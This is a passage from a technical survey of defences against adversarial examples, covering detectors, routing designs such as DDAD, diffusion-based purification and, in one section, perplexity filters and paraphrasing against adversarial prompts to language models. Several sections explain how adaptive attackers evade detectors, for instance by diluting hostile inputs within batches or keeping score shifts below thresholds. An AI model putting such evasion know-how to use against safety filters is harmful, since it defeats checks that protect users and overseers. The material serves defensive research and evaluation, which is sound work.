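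The architecture probably explains much of that gap. The autoencoder compresses each CIFAR-10 image to 40 numbers, and the version trained on pixels scored between 16.2% and 16.6% under every attack tested, weak or strong. If surviving perturbations were the cause, the score should vary with the attack. More likely, 40 numbers are too few to reconstruct an image that the classifier can recognise, though they are enough to encode its prediction. MagNet's autoencoders, which have no such bottleneck, train on pixels and keep a clean accuracy of 89%. The experiment does show that a strongly compressing autoencoder needs the prediction loss. However, that loss ties the autoencoder to one classifier, so replacing the classifier means retraining the autoencoder.

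Vacanti and Van Looveren also ran their detector on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary damage such as blur, noise and changed brightness. Where the damage changed a correct predicted label to a wrong one, the average score was 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as where the label stayed the same. A high score therefore indicates that a prediction is fragile, whatever the cause. This makes the detector useful for monitoring equipment for failures, but a flag does not prove that an attack occurred.

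The methods differ mainly in what they do to the input and how they compare the results:

| Method | Transformation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet's divergence detector | autoencoder trained on pixels | Jensen-Shannon divergence at two temperatures |
| Feature squeezing | fixed image filters | largest L1 distance between probabilities |
| Vacanti and Van Looveren | autoencoder trained on predictions | Kullback-Leibler divergence, the KL above |
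| Bai and colleagues | learned noise | change in the speaker similarity score |

The last of these applies the idea to speaker verification. A speaker verification system returns a single similarity score for two recordings instead of class probabilities, so Bai and colleagues use the absolute difference between the scores before and after purification. To purify a recording, they mix in a noise signal that a network predicts for it. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean recordings, they detected 96.6% of the adversarial examples from a 50-step PGD attack on the undefended system.

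However, only the threshold is free of attack data. The noise predictor was trained on adversarial examples from the same 50-step attack against the same verification model, which is the dependence MagNet was designed to avoid. Plain Gaussian noise, which needs no training, detected 94.6% of the attacks at the same false positive rate. Such noise may be a poor way to repair an input, but it detected fragile predictions nearly as well as any method tested.

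## Deciding what to do with a flagged input

The builder of a defense has to decide what happens to an input after the detector flags it. MagNet rejects flagged inputs and transforms the rest. A simpler system has no detector and transforms every input. A third design, routing, transforms only the flagged inputs and passes the others to the classifier unchanged.

### Rejecting, repairing and routing

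Accuracy on clean inputs depends on three numbers: the static model's clean accuracy a, its accuracy b on clean inputs after the transformation, and the share f of clean inputs that the detector flags. If the detector is equally likely to flag inputs that the classifier gets right and inputs that it gets wrong, clean accuracy is (1 − f)·b for MagNet's design, b for transforming everything, and (1 − f)·a + f·b for routing. MagNet's figures on CIFAR-10 are roughly a = 90.6%, b = 89.0% and f = 2.5%.

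Suppose the detector catches 80% of attacked inputs, the transformation restores the right label for 70% of both the caught and the missed inputs, and the static model misclassifies every attacked input. The table combines these three invented figures with MagNet's figures for clean inputs.

| Design | Clean, labelled correctly | Clean, rejected | Attacked, labelled correctly | Attacked, rejected | Work per clean input |
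|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject flagged, transform the rest | 86.8% | 2.5% | 14% | 80% | detector and transformation |
| Transform everything | 89.0% | none | 70% | none | transformation |
| Transform only flagged | 90.6% | none | 56% | none | detector, rarely the transformation |

Of the three designs, routing works best on clean inputs but worst on attacked ones, because it is the only one that sends attacks the detector misses to the undefended classifier. MagNet's reformer is meant to handle those attacks.

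Rejecting flagged inputs works best on attacked inputs if a refusal counts as a success, but it loses data. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of medical images of rare diseases, where every image matters. The loss is greater when a detector tests whole batches, because rejecting a batch also discards its clean images.

Routing saves computing time only if the detector takes much less time than the transformation. It would save MagNet almost no time, since MagNet's detectors already run small autoencoders on every input. It saves a lot when the transformation is a diffusion model that takes many seconds per input.

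### DDAD's detector

DDAD (Distributional-Discrepancy-based Adversarial Defense) is a routing defence. Zhang and colleagues call it "two-pronged", the term Meng and Chen used for MagNet. Zhang and colleagues name MagNet as the only earlier defence with a similar structure, but leave it out of their comparison because they consider it outdated. *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, shortens the name to DAD.

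The detector compares a batch of incoming images with a reference batch of clean ones. Its statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let k(x, z) be a kernel, a function that measures how similar two images are. Then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2·E[k(x, z)]

where x and x′ are clean images, z and z′ are incoming ones, and E is the average over pairs. If two clean images have an average similarity of 0.30, two incoming ones 0.34, and one of each 0.25, then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.34 − 0.50 = 0.14. If both batches come from the same distribution, it is zero apart from sampling error.

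How well MMD detects adversarial data depends heavily on the kernel. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), earlier MMD tests had failed to tell adversarial data from natural data. DDAD's kernel multiplies a similarity between the raw images by one based on their features in the classifier's second-last layer. Zhang and colleagues tune the kernel on clean and adversarial images to maximise MMD² divided by its standard deviation, so that the test detects the difference between them as reliably as possible. They call the tuned statistic MMD-OPT.

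### The denoiser and the routing rule

The same statistic then helps to train the denoiser g. Zhang and colleagues attack clean images, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and train g to minimise

MMD-OPT(clean images, g(noisy attacked images)) + 0.01 · L

where L is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the denoised images. The first term only requires the outputs as a group to resemble clean images. It could be small even if g turned every attacked cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a cat, so the second term is needed to keep each image in its class. Unlike MagNet, DDAD therefore needs labels, adversarial examples and access to the classifier. The training attack differs from those in the main tests, which reduces the risk that the denoiser merely learned to undo one attack.

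At run time, the system computes MMD-OPT between the reference batch and the incoming batch. If the value is below a threshold t, the whole incoming batch goes to the classifier unchanged. Otherwise, it all goes through the denoiser first. The threshold is 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet.

The main test used PGD with EOT, which averages the gradient over random draws of the noise. The attack ran for 200 steps on CIFAR-10 and 20 steps on ImageNet, with 20 draws per step on both.

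| Dataset and classifier | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8/255, maximum norm | 94.16% | 67.53% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.5, Euclidean norm | 94.16% | 84.38% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255, maximum norm | 78.61% | 53.85% |

For comparison, the best adversarially trained network of the same size in the first row's test had 87.5% clean accuracy and 63.4% robust accuracy, the latter measured under a different attack.

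Zhang and colleagues also ran the denoiser on every input, which shows what routing contributes:

| CIFAR-10 | Clean | Robust, 8/255 | Robust, Euclidean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise everything | 85.07% | 71.76% | 85.01% |
| Denoise flagged batches only | 94.16% | 67.53% | 84.37% |

Compared with denoising everything, routing gains 9.1 points of clean accuracy and loses 4.2 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. If every batch were either fully clean or fully attacked, denoising everything would be more accurate overall only when more than 68% of the batches were attacked.

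DDAD takes only 32 seconds to process all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on one GPU. The main delay comes from waiting for a batch to fill. Clean accuracy became stable only at batches of about 100, and at one request per second, the first input in a batch of 100 waits 99 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest queueing inputs where they arrive quickly, or using the method to clean a dataset before training on it, where waiting doesn't matter.

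### One hostile image among clean ones

In the main test, every image in an attacked batch is adversarial, which is unlikely to be the case when an attacker submits a single image to a busy service.

If a share p of the batch is adversarial, the batch's average position in the kernel's representation moves a fraction p of the way from the clean average to the adversarial one. MMD² is the square of that displacement, so it falls to p² times its value for a fully adversarial batch. With one adversarial image in 100, it falls to one ten-thousandth of that value. If similarities lie between 0 and 1, MMD² can't exceed 2, so that image adds at most 0.0002 on average. Both of DDAD's thresholds are at least 100 times higher, so the batch passes and the attacker faces the static model.

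The ImageNet threshold of 0.02 has little margin, even for batches made up mostly of attacked images. Lowering it to 0.015 or below reduced clean accuracy by 2 points, probably because the detector flagged some clean batches. Robust accuracy was 53.75% at every threshold up to 0.025 and 0.46% from 0.030 upwards, so batches of 100 attacked images seem to score between 0.025 and 0.030. Replacing 20 of those images with clean ones multiplies the score by 0.64, to 0.019 at most, so the detector would probably miss the batch.

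Zhang and colleagues did test mixed batches on CIFAR-10, and the results look reassuring at first:

| Share of the batch that is adversarial | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole batch | 91.2% | 87.2% | 81.8% | 77.8% | 67.5% |

When 10% of the images were adversarial, most batches must have passed without denoising, because denoising would have limited accuracy to 86.6% even if every adversarial image were then classified correctly. In a batch of 100 that isn't denoised, the 90 clean images account for about 84.7 correct labels. The ten adversarial images must account for the other 6.5, so the undefended classifier labelled about 65% of them correctly. Under a direct attack, it would label almost none of them correctly.

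This is probably because Zhang and colleagues computed the hostile images against the denoiser, then put them in batches that never reached it. An attacker who expected the batch to pass would attack the static model instead. Accuracy on the whole batch would still be a respectable 84.7%, but every hostile image would fool the model.

An attacker who can fill part of the queue can also cause errors on other users' inputs. Once roughly 30% of a batch is adversarial, the detector flags the whole batch and the denoiser processes the clean images too, which lowers their accuracy from 94% to 85%.

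Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the router partly helps, because missed attacks then don't reach an undefended model. Zhang and colleagues tried this with batches of 25. Adding DDAD raised such a classifier's accuracy from 71.9% to 72.8% when 10% of each batch was adversarial, and from 44.1% to 45.8% when the whole batch was. Nearly all of the robustness came from the classifier, and the combined system lost the clean accuracy that had made DDAD attractive.

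Another remedy is a statistic that works on smaller batches. In *USAD*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that an MMD test caught 91% of fully adversarial batches of 100, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. Their replacement statistic compares how widely the classifier's features spread and how they respond to added Gaussian noise. It detected nearly every fully adversarial batch of ten at a budget of 4/255. It should also cope better with mixtures, because a difference in spread shrinks roughly in proportion to p rather than p². But Zhou and colleagues tested no mixture that was less than 20% adversarial, and one adversarial image in a batch of ten is only 10%. They note that the test detects any change in the relevant properties of the data, including harmless ones. They propose using it as a monitor whose alarm triggers other defences or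 a human inspection.

### When the risk bound is informative

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect DDAD to withstand informed attackers. Let R(C) be the classifier's error rate on the clean distribution C, and R(A) its error rate on the adversarial distribution A. If attacks never change the true label, then

R(A) ≤ R(C) + d₁(C, A)

Here d₁ is the L1 divergence, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that C and A give to the same set of images. An attacker who wants to evade the detector must make A resemble C. Zhang and colleagues argue that this lowers d₁ and with it the error rate, which defeats the purpose of the attack.

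The bound is correct but often uninformative, because d₁ can reach 2 and an error rate can't exceed 1. With a clean error rate of 6%, it rules nothing out once d₁ reaches 0.94. It can be tightened slightly by halving the last term, since the error rates can differ by at most the largest difference in the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. Even then, the bound guarantees the 67.5% robust accuracy that DDAD reports only if d₁ is at most about 0.53.

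Adversarial examples can easily exceed these limits. Suppose, as in the earlier example in the plane, that clean data lie exactly on a line and the attack moves every point slightly off it. The line has probability 1 under C and 0 under A, so d₁ is 2 no matter how small the movement is. If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, as these defences assume, the bound is uninformative for the same reason.

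The best possible test of a single input has a detection rate that exceeds its false positive rate by d₁/2. The original bound is informative only if this difference is at most about 47 percentage points, so it applies only where adversarial examples are hard to detect one at a time.

DDAD also measures MMD instead of d₁, and a small MMD doesn't imply a small d₁. With a smooth kernel, points just off the line are almost as similar to the clean data as points on it, so MMD is close to zero while d₁ is still 2. An attacker can therefore lower MMD without lowering d₁, the quantity in the bound.

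The bound does apply when attacks are rare. If 1% of a stream is hostile, d₁ between the stream and clean data is at most 0.02, so attacks can add at most 2 percentage points to the error rate (1 point with the tighter argument). This holds for any classifier, defended or not, but it doesn't limit the error rate on the hostile images themselves.

### How strong was the attack on DDAD?

Zhang and colleagues describe their test as an adaptive white-box attack on the whole defence, and it does include the routing rule. But in the published pseudocode, each step moves the images in the direction that increases MMD-OPT plus 0.01 times the classification loss. An attacker trying to get past the detector should increase the loss but decrease MMD-OPT. If the code matches the pseudocode, the attack made its batches easier to detect, and 67.53% and 53.85% are weak upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

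The results for different thresholds also suggest a weak attack. Under the Euclidean attack on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 73.4% at thresholds up to 0.10 and 84.4% from 0.50 upwards. A higher threshold sends more attacked batches to the undefended classifier, so the 11-point gain probably means the attack became less effective. The main results use the higher figure.

No outside group appears to have published an attack on DDAD as of December 2026, so the case against its reported figures rests on the paper's own pseudocode and ablations. A proper test would use an attack that tries to lower MMD-OPT, and would vary the share of adversarial images in the batch.

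### Purifying audio only when the score shifts

A router that tests each input separately avoids the batch problem. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) presents one for classifiers that tell genuine speech from synthetic speech. The router is meant to stop an attacker who adds a faint perturbation to a fake recording so that the classifier accepts it as genuine.

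The defence first purifies the recording lightly, by adding a little noise to its spectrogram and removing it with a diffusion model. It then compares the classifier's "genuine" score before and after, much as MagNet's divergence detector does. If the score falls by more than a threshold, the defence purifies the original recording again with far more noise and classifies the result. Otherwise it classifies the original. The threshold is the mean fall on unattacked recordings plus a multiple of the standard deviation. That multiple and both noise levels come from a search that used the same three kinds of attack as the final test.

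An ablation on development data isolates the effect of this gate for a classifier called AASIST. The figures below are equal error rates, as in the speaker verification tests. The attacker did not know about the defence.

| Purification | Noise level | No attack | PGD, maximum norm | PGD, Euclidean | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input, best single level | 160 | 1.9% | 20.8% | 17.6% | 9.0% |
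| Every input, strong | 280 | 6.3% | 24.4% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| Flagged inputs only, strong | 280 | 2.3% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% |

Even under attack, purifying every input strongly works worse than purifying every input moderately, because the error rate also depends on the genuine recordings, and purification makes those harder to tell from fakes. The gate leaves most genuine recordings unpurified, so purification can be stronger without doing too much damage. The two other classifiers showed the same pattern, though the gain was small on one of them.

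The gate also saves time on ordinary inputs. On one GPU, the light purification takes 6 seconds and the strong one 42, so an unattacked recording takes 8 seconds on average and an attacked one 45. Purifying every recording at level 160 would take about 24 seconds per recording. Anyone who can trigger the gate on purpose can make the system spend more than five times as long on a recording as it normally would.

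Kayhan and Yan then let the attacker optimise against the whole defence, using EOT and BPDA, which replaces the purification with a simple substitute when computing gradients. The share of attacked recordings that the gate flagged fell from 93% to 33% on AASIST and from 94% to 34% on a second classifier, RawGAT-ST. The optimised attacks kept the score shift just below the threshold, so about two thirds of the attacked recordings went to the classifier unpurified.

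| Equal error rate under the adaptive attack | AASIST | RawGAT-ST |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 64.2% | 23.3% |
| Rounding the audio samples | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Purifying everything | 26.7% | 14.2% |
| Gated purification | 25.0% | 13.3% |

The gated defence still helps, because an attack that must keep the score stable has less freedom to fool the classifier. But it beat purifying every input by only two recordings on one classifier and one on the other. The test used 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings, so each recording changes the result by 0.8 points. On AASIST, simply rounding the audio samples did better than either defence.

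The attack also ran for only 20 steps, with 8 random draws per step. Even without a defence, the maximum-norm attack on RawGAT-ST had needed 100 steps to succeed on 73% of recordings. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer attack might do more damage, and suggest randomly varying the strength of the light purification.

### Purification as a sign of tampering with images

The score shift can also be useful without any repair. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) tried to detect fake faces perturbed to get past deepfake classifiers. They applied a 3 × 3 median filter and measured how far the classifier's logit moved.

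With a classifier called EFFORT, the shift separated attacked from unattacked images with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the source of the images. (AUROC is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random unattacked one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The 0.98 was for Kim and colleagues' own attack, which had targeted twelve classifiers, including EFFORT. Five other classifiers built on the same pretrained network mostly did much worse, and they could not explain why.

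They also ran into the saturation problem that led Meng and Chen to use a temperature. For one classifier, the average shift was 31 logits on attacked images and 0.85 on real ones. When they computed the shift from rounded probabilities instead, the average on attacked images fell to 0.3, and the shift no longer distinguished them from real ones.

Ordinary JPEG compression is a more serious obstacle. Saving the images at quality 80 lowered EFFORT's AUROC to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at quality 70 or below no combination of filters gave a usable signal. Two earlier detectors by Kim and colleagues had also failed. One, based on how eight classifiers responded to cropping, had an AUROC of 0.98 in development but then flagged 87% of the real images that seemed to have a JPEG quality below 50. The other, based on distances between internal features, was perfect on a pilot set of 100 images per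 category but caught nothing on the full test set of 24,404.

These detectors are so sensitive to image quality that rejecting flagged inputs would discard most heavily compressed photographs. Sending flagged inputs for repair or to a human reviewer does less harm. Kim and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at the shift, but they expect one designed around EFFORT could evade both the classifier and the signal.

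### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing for text

The detector and the reformer have close counterparts among defences for language models. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, evaluated a perplexity filter and paraphrasing against prompts that contain odd-looking, machine-generated text.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, the words or word pieces that the model reads, it is

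exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter flags a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Averaging can hide a small abnormal part, as it can in DDAD's batches. If 100 fluent tokens have a perplexity of 20 and ten odd ones have a perplexity of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 33. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a version that checks the prompt in short windows and flags it if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold.

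Paraphrasing serves as the reformer for prompts. A second language model rewrites the prompt, ideally keeping its meaning but changing the exact wording the attack depends on. This requires an extra model call and can lose details that a harmless prompt needs, such as the exact text of a program. A builder can reject what the filter flags and paraphrase the rest, paraphrase everything, or paraphrase only what the filter flags, with the same trade-offs as for images. Such pairings of filter and reformer have since worked well against crude attacks but much less well against attackers who planned for them.

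## Using a generative model as the transformation

MagNet's small autoencoder learns what patches of photographs look like but not what whole objects look like, so its projection onto the data manifold is rough. Later defenses therefore replaced it with a generative model, a network trained to produce new images that resemble its training data. Such a network should model normal images better and so project inputs onto the manifold more accurately.

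### Searching a generator's outputs

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a short vector z of random numbers into an image, while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Defense-GAN keeps only the trained generator. For an input x, it looks for the vector z* that minimises

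‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier, which therefore sees only images that the generator can make. The search takes L steps of gradient descent from each of R random starting points, because a single run often gets stuck in a poor local minimum. The main tests used L = 200 and R = 10. The distance that remains at the end can serve as a detection score, like MagNet's reconstruction error. (APE-GAN, from the same period, avoids the search by training a generator to clean an image in one pass.)

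Accuracy on attacked digits fell once the number of search steps, L, passed a certain value, because the later steps began to reproduce the perturbation.

Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on MNIST with four classifiers and three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3, a variant with a random first step, and Carlini-Wagner. They reported accuracies of 91.6% to 98.9%, compared with 2.1% to 19.1% for MagNet. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, Defense-GAN's accuracy was 62.9% to 89.6% against the two gradient sign attacks.

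The paper's other results cast doubt on the white-box figures. Samangouei and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could only query the classifier, by running the fast gradient sign method on a substitute network. With the same budget of 0.3, this transfer attack left MNIST accuracy at 88.4% to 93.6%, while the white-box attack left it at 95.6% to 98.9%. A white-box attacker could have used the transferred examples too, so the gradients through 200 search steps were evidently poor. Samangouei and colleagues count the difficulty of getting useful gradients as an advantage of the defence.

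### Raising the likelihood inside a box

A GAN can produce images but doesn't give the probability of an existing one. An autoregressive model does, by predicting each pixel value from the values before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

*PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns a probability to each of the 256 possible levels of every colour value. PixelDefend works through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable level within a distance ε of the original. This greedy procedure only approximates the most probable image whose values all lie within ε of the original. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that a single model serves as both the detector and the reformer, which are separate in MagNet, because a low likelihood also marks an input as suspicious.

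The box limits the damage that purification can do. If the attacker and the defender can each change a pixel value by at most 8/255, no value ends up more than 16/255 from its original, so a person would still see the same object. But the defender has to choose ε without knowing the attacker's budget, and a box that is too small may not contain the clean image.

PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy under attack for an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Song and colleagues used attacks that did not differentiate through the purifier, which they thought impractical. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found a way around this difficulty and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

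### Following the score

The score of an image is the gradient of its log-probability, ∇ log p(x), which is the direction in which the image becomes more probable fastest. A network can learn it by learning to remove noise. If y is a clean image X plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the best estimate of the clean image is

E[X | y] = y + σ² · s(y; σ)

where s is the score of images with that amount of noise. A good denoiser therefore provides the score, and all the remaining methods in this section rely on that.

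In *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models*, Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021) trained such a network at several noise levels. Their defence adds noise to the input, takes a few steps along the score, and averages the classifier's predictions over several runs with different noise. On CIFAR-10, it had a clean accuracy of 86.1% and a robust accuracy of 70.0% against an attack combining BPDA and EOT at 8/255.

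### DiffPure

A diffusion model has a forward process, which adds noise to an image until only noise is left, and a reverse process, which removes noise step by step to generate an image. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which runs the forward process only part of the way and then runs the reverse process. It uses an existing diffusion model and classifier, so the defender doesn't have to train anything.

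Time runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. The defender chooses a time t* and computes the noisy image in one step:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε, where α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

Here xₐ is the input, ε is standard Gaussian noise, and β(s) is the rate at which the process adds noise. The defence then solves the reverse equation from t* back to 0:

dx = −½ β(t) · [x + 2·s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

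Because dt is negative, the first term moves the image along the score and restores its contrast. The second term adds a little fresh noise at every step. The classifier then labels the image at time 0.

With the usual noise schedule, t* = 0.1 gives α ≈ 0.90. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 relative to the image, which is more than five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation.

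Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between noisy clean images and noisy attacked images shrinks as t grows. This supports adding noise but doesn't show how much is enough. If an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are still centred about ten standard deviations apart at t* = 0.1, because small shifts in 3,072 values add up. The noise alone therefore doesn't hide the perturbation from someone who knows its direction, and DiffPure also needs the reverse process to remove it.

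DiffPure's main reported result was 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 89.0% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, trained without extra data, had 65.2% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure had 40.9% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with 20 random draws per gradient. Nie and colleagues computed gradients through the reverse process with the adjoint method, a memory-saving approximation. A later attack with better gradients reduced CIFAR-10 robust accuracy to 46.8%.

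DiffPure does not depend on the attacker's choice of norm. At t* = 0.125, one classifier defended with it had 70.0% accuracy against attacks bounded by 8/255 in the maximum norm, 70.9% against attacks bounded by 1 in the Euclidean norm, and 55.0% against small spatial distortions. A network adversarially trained for the maximum norm had 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% accuracy against the same attacks.

Removing the fresh noise from the reverse process raised clean accuracy slightly, to 90.8%, but robust accuracy fell sharply, to 39.9%. Nie and colleagues suggest that randomness makes the defence stronger. The noise could also have made the attack's gradients worse, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

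### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much removes the features that identify the object. The reverse process then still returns a convincing image, but perhaps one of another class. Nie and colleagues bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x, with high probability, by

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁·√(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂·γ

where δ is the perturbation, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and γ = ½∫β grows with t*. The bound is very loose. On CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone is about eight times the length of a full 8/255 perturbation, so only experiments can find the best setting.

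Nie and colleagues report results at two noise levels on each of two datasets. CelebA-HQ contains photographs of faces, and the classifier had to decide whether the person wore glasses. The attack was BPDA with EOT.

| Dataset and budget | t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.075 | 91.0% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.1 | 89.0% | 81.4% |
| CelebA-HQ, 16/255 | 0.4 | 93.9% | 89.5% |
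| CelebA-HQ, 16/255 | 0.5 | 93.8% | 90.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the extra noise gained 4 points of robust accuracy and cost 2 points of clean accuracy. The faces tolerate far more noise, probably because the images are much larger and glasses are a coarse feature. The best level also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for the maximum norm and 0.075 for a Euclidean budget of 0.5, which allows a much shorter perturbation. (Their discussion gives these two values the other way round, which contradicts both their tables and their explanation.)

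*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports results for t* from 0.03 to 0.3 under a stronger attack, PGD with EOT. Clean accuracy fell as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose from 44.8% at t* = 0.1 to a peak of 50.4% at 0.2 and then declined. A defender who tunes the noise against a weak attack may therefore add too little.

One way to reduce the trade-off is to average predictions over several purification runs. With 40 runs at t* = 0.2, Lee and Kim recovered 8 points of clean accuracy without losing robust accuracy. Another is to purify repeatedly with less noise per round. Wang, Lyu and colleagues do this in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) so that later rounds can remove what earlier ones left behind. Lee and Kim's own defence runs eight rounds, with t* = 0.03 in the first four, 0.05 in the next two and 0.125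 in the last two. Its accuracy was 55.8% under their attack and 90.2% on clean inputs.

A defence can also choose how much noise to add to each input. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) bases that choice on the length of the score vector, which tends to differ between clean and adversarial images and varies with the size of the perturbation. This is a gradual version of routing, in which suspicious inputs get more noise and the rest keep their detail. It probably shares routing's weakness, since an attacker who can make the score look normal can get an adversarial input through with less purification.

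### More noise with a correction

NADD (Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense; Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds far more noise than DiffPure and uses the original input to guide the reconstruction. Its noise has a standard deviation of 16, compared with 0.34 in the same units for DiffPure at t* = 0.1. That much noise hides almost all of the picture, so without that guidance the reverse process would return an unrelated image.

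NADD therefore mixes each reverse step with a target near the input:

new image = (1 − w) · (ordinary reverse step) + w · (x + u)

The vector u points in a random direction, and its length is drawn from a fixed range, which Nguyen and colleagues call a ring. The ring's outer edge keeps the target similar to the input, and its inner edge prevents the target from reproducing the input along with its perturbation. The weight w shrinks as the noise does and drops to zero once the noise level falls below a cutoff. NADD also injects extra noise during the reverse process.

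The cutoff matters more than the ring. Without it, robust accuracy was close to zero because the correction restored the perturbation. The best results came from stopping the correction at a noise level of about 0.4 to 0.6, and stopping earlier lowered clean accuracy. In the same units, DiffPure's noise is 0.34 at t* = 0.1 and 0.72 at t* = 0.2, so NADD's uncorrected final stage covers much the same range of noise as DiffPure. Clean accuracy hardly changed when Nguyen and colleagues varied the initial noise from 0.5 to 32, which suggests that most of the information about the image comes through the correction. NADD probably still has the old trade-off, but it now depends on the cutoff instead of t*.

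On ImageNet at 4/255, Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD has 76.2% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which they call a record, 2.07 points above Lee and Kim's defence. But their figures for Lee and Kim's defence and for DiffPure come from Lee and Kim, who used PGD with EOT, usually a harder test for these defences. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where Nguyen and colleagues ran both attacks, NADD's robust accuracy was 71.1% under AutoAttack and 59.5% under PGD with EOT. The sampling error on 512 test images is also about 2 points, so the ImageNet lead is weak evidence that NADD is more robust. The gain in clean accuracy, about 5 points over DiffPure, is more convincing.

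### Optimising the image directly

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, dispense with the reverse process and repeatedly adjust the image itself. At each of 20 steps, their defence adds a small and a large amount of noise to separate copies of the current image and denoises both. The lightly noised copy gives a detailed estimate u_f that may retain some of the perturbation. The heavily noised copy gives a smoother estimate u_c that retains less of it but may have lost important details. The defence combines them into a target

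u = u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

and moves the image towards it. With γ between 0 and 1, the target lies between the two estimates. With γ above 1, it goes past the detailed one and exaggerates the details that the smooth one lacks. Wesego and Rooshenas tested several values on CIFAR-10:

| γ | Clean | Robust, 8/255 maximum norm | Robust, 0.5 Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.3% | 73.6% | 57.5% |
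| 1.0 | 91.5% | 85.9% | 63.4% |
| 1.5 | 93.1% | 87.0% | 69.3% |
| 2.0 | 93.0% | 79.7% | 72.9% |
| 3.0 | 91.5% | 55.8% | 66.3% |

Penalizing disagreement between the two estimates raised the Euclidean figure at γ = 1.5 from 69.3% to 89.1% but barely changed the maximum-norm figure.

The main result, 88.6% at 8/255, comes from a version with three noise levels. It was tested using PGD with EOT, but the attack approximated the gradient through all 20 steps with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with gradients through the whole optimisation, the two-level version classified 71.1% of 128 images correctly. This is a better measure of the defence's robustness, though the small sample leaves an error of about 4 points either way. Adding a learned model of adversarial perturbations raised the result to 87.5%, but this again requires training on attacks.

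PurSAMERE also optimises the image, but without randomness. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, wanted a defence whose measured accuracy would not depend on keeping random draws from the attacker. They minimise an averaged form of MagNet's reconstruction error,

R(x; σ) = (1/σ²) · E‖x − D(x + σξ)‖²

where D is the denoiser and ξ is Gaussian noise, which they fix in advance. For small σ and an image with d values, this is approximately

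d + σ² · ( ‖s(x)‖² + 2 · tr ∇s(x) )

The squared score is smallest where the probability is flat, which includes peaks, troughs and saddle points. The trace measures the curvature of the log-probability and is negative at a peak, so minimising the sum favours peaks. Yoon and colleagues' method only follows the score, and Hoang and colleagues argue that it can therefore stop at a saddle point. An imperfect denoiser also creates false minima, which are usually narrow. To avoid them, PurSAMERE computes each gradient at a nearby point where the error is higher, a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation.

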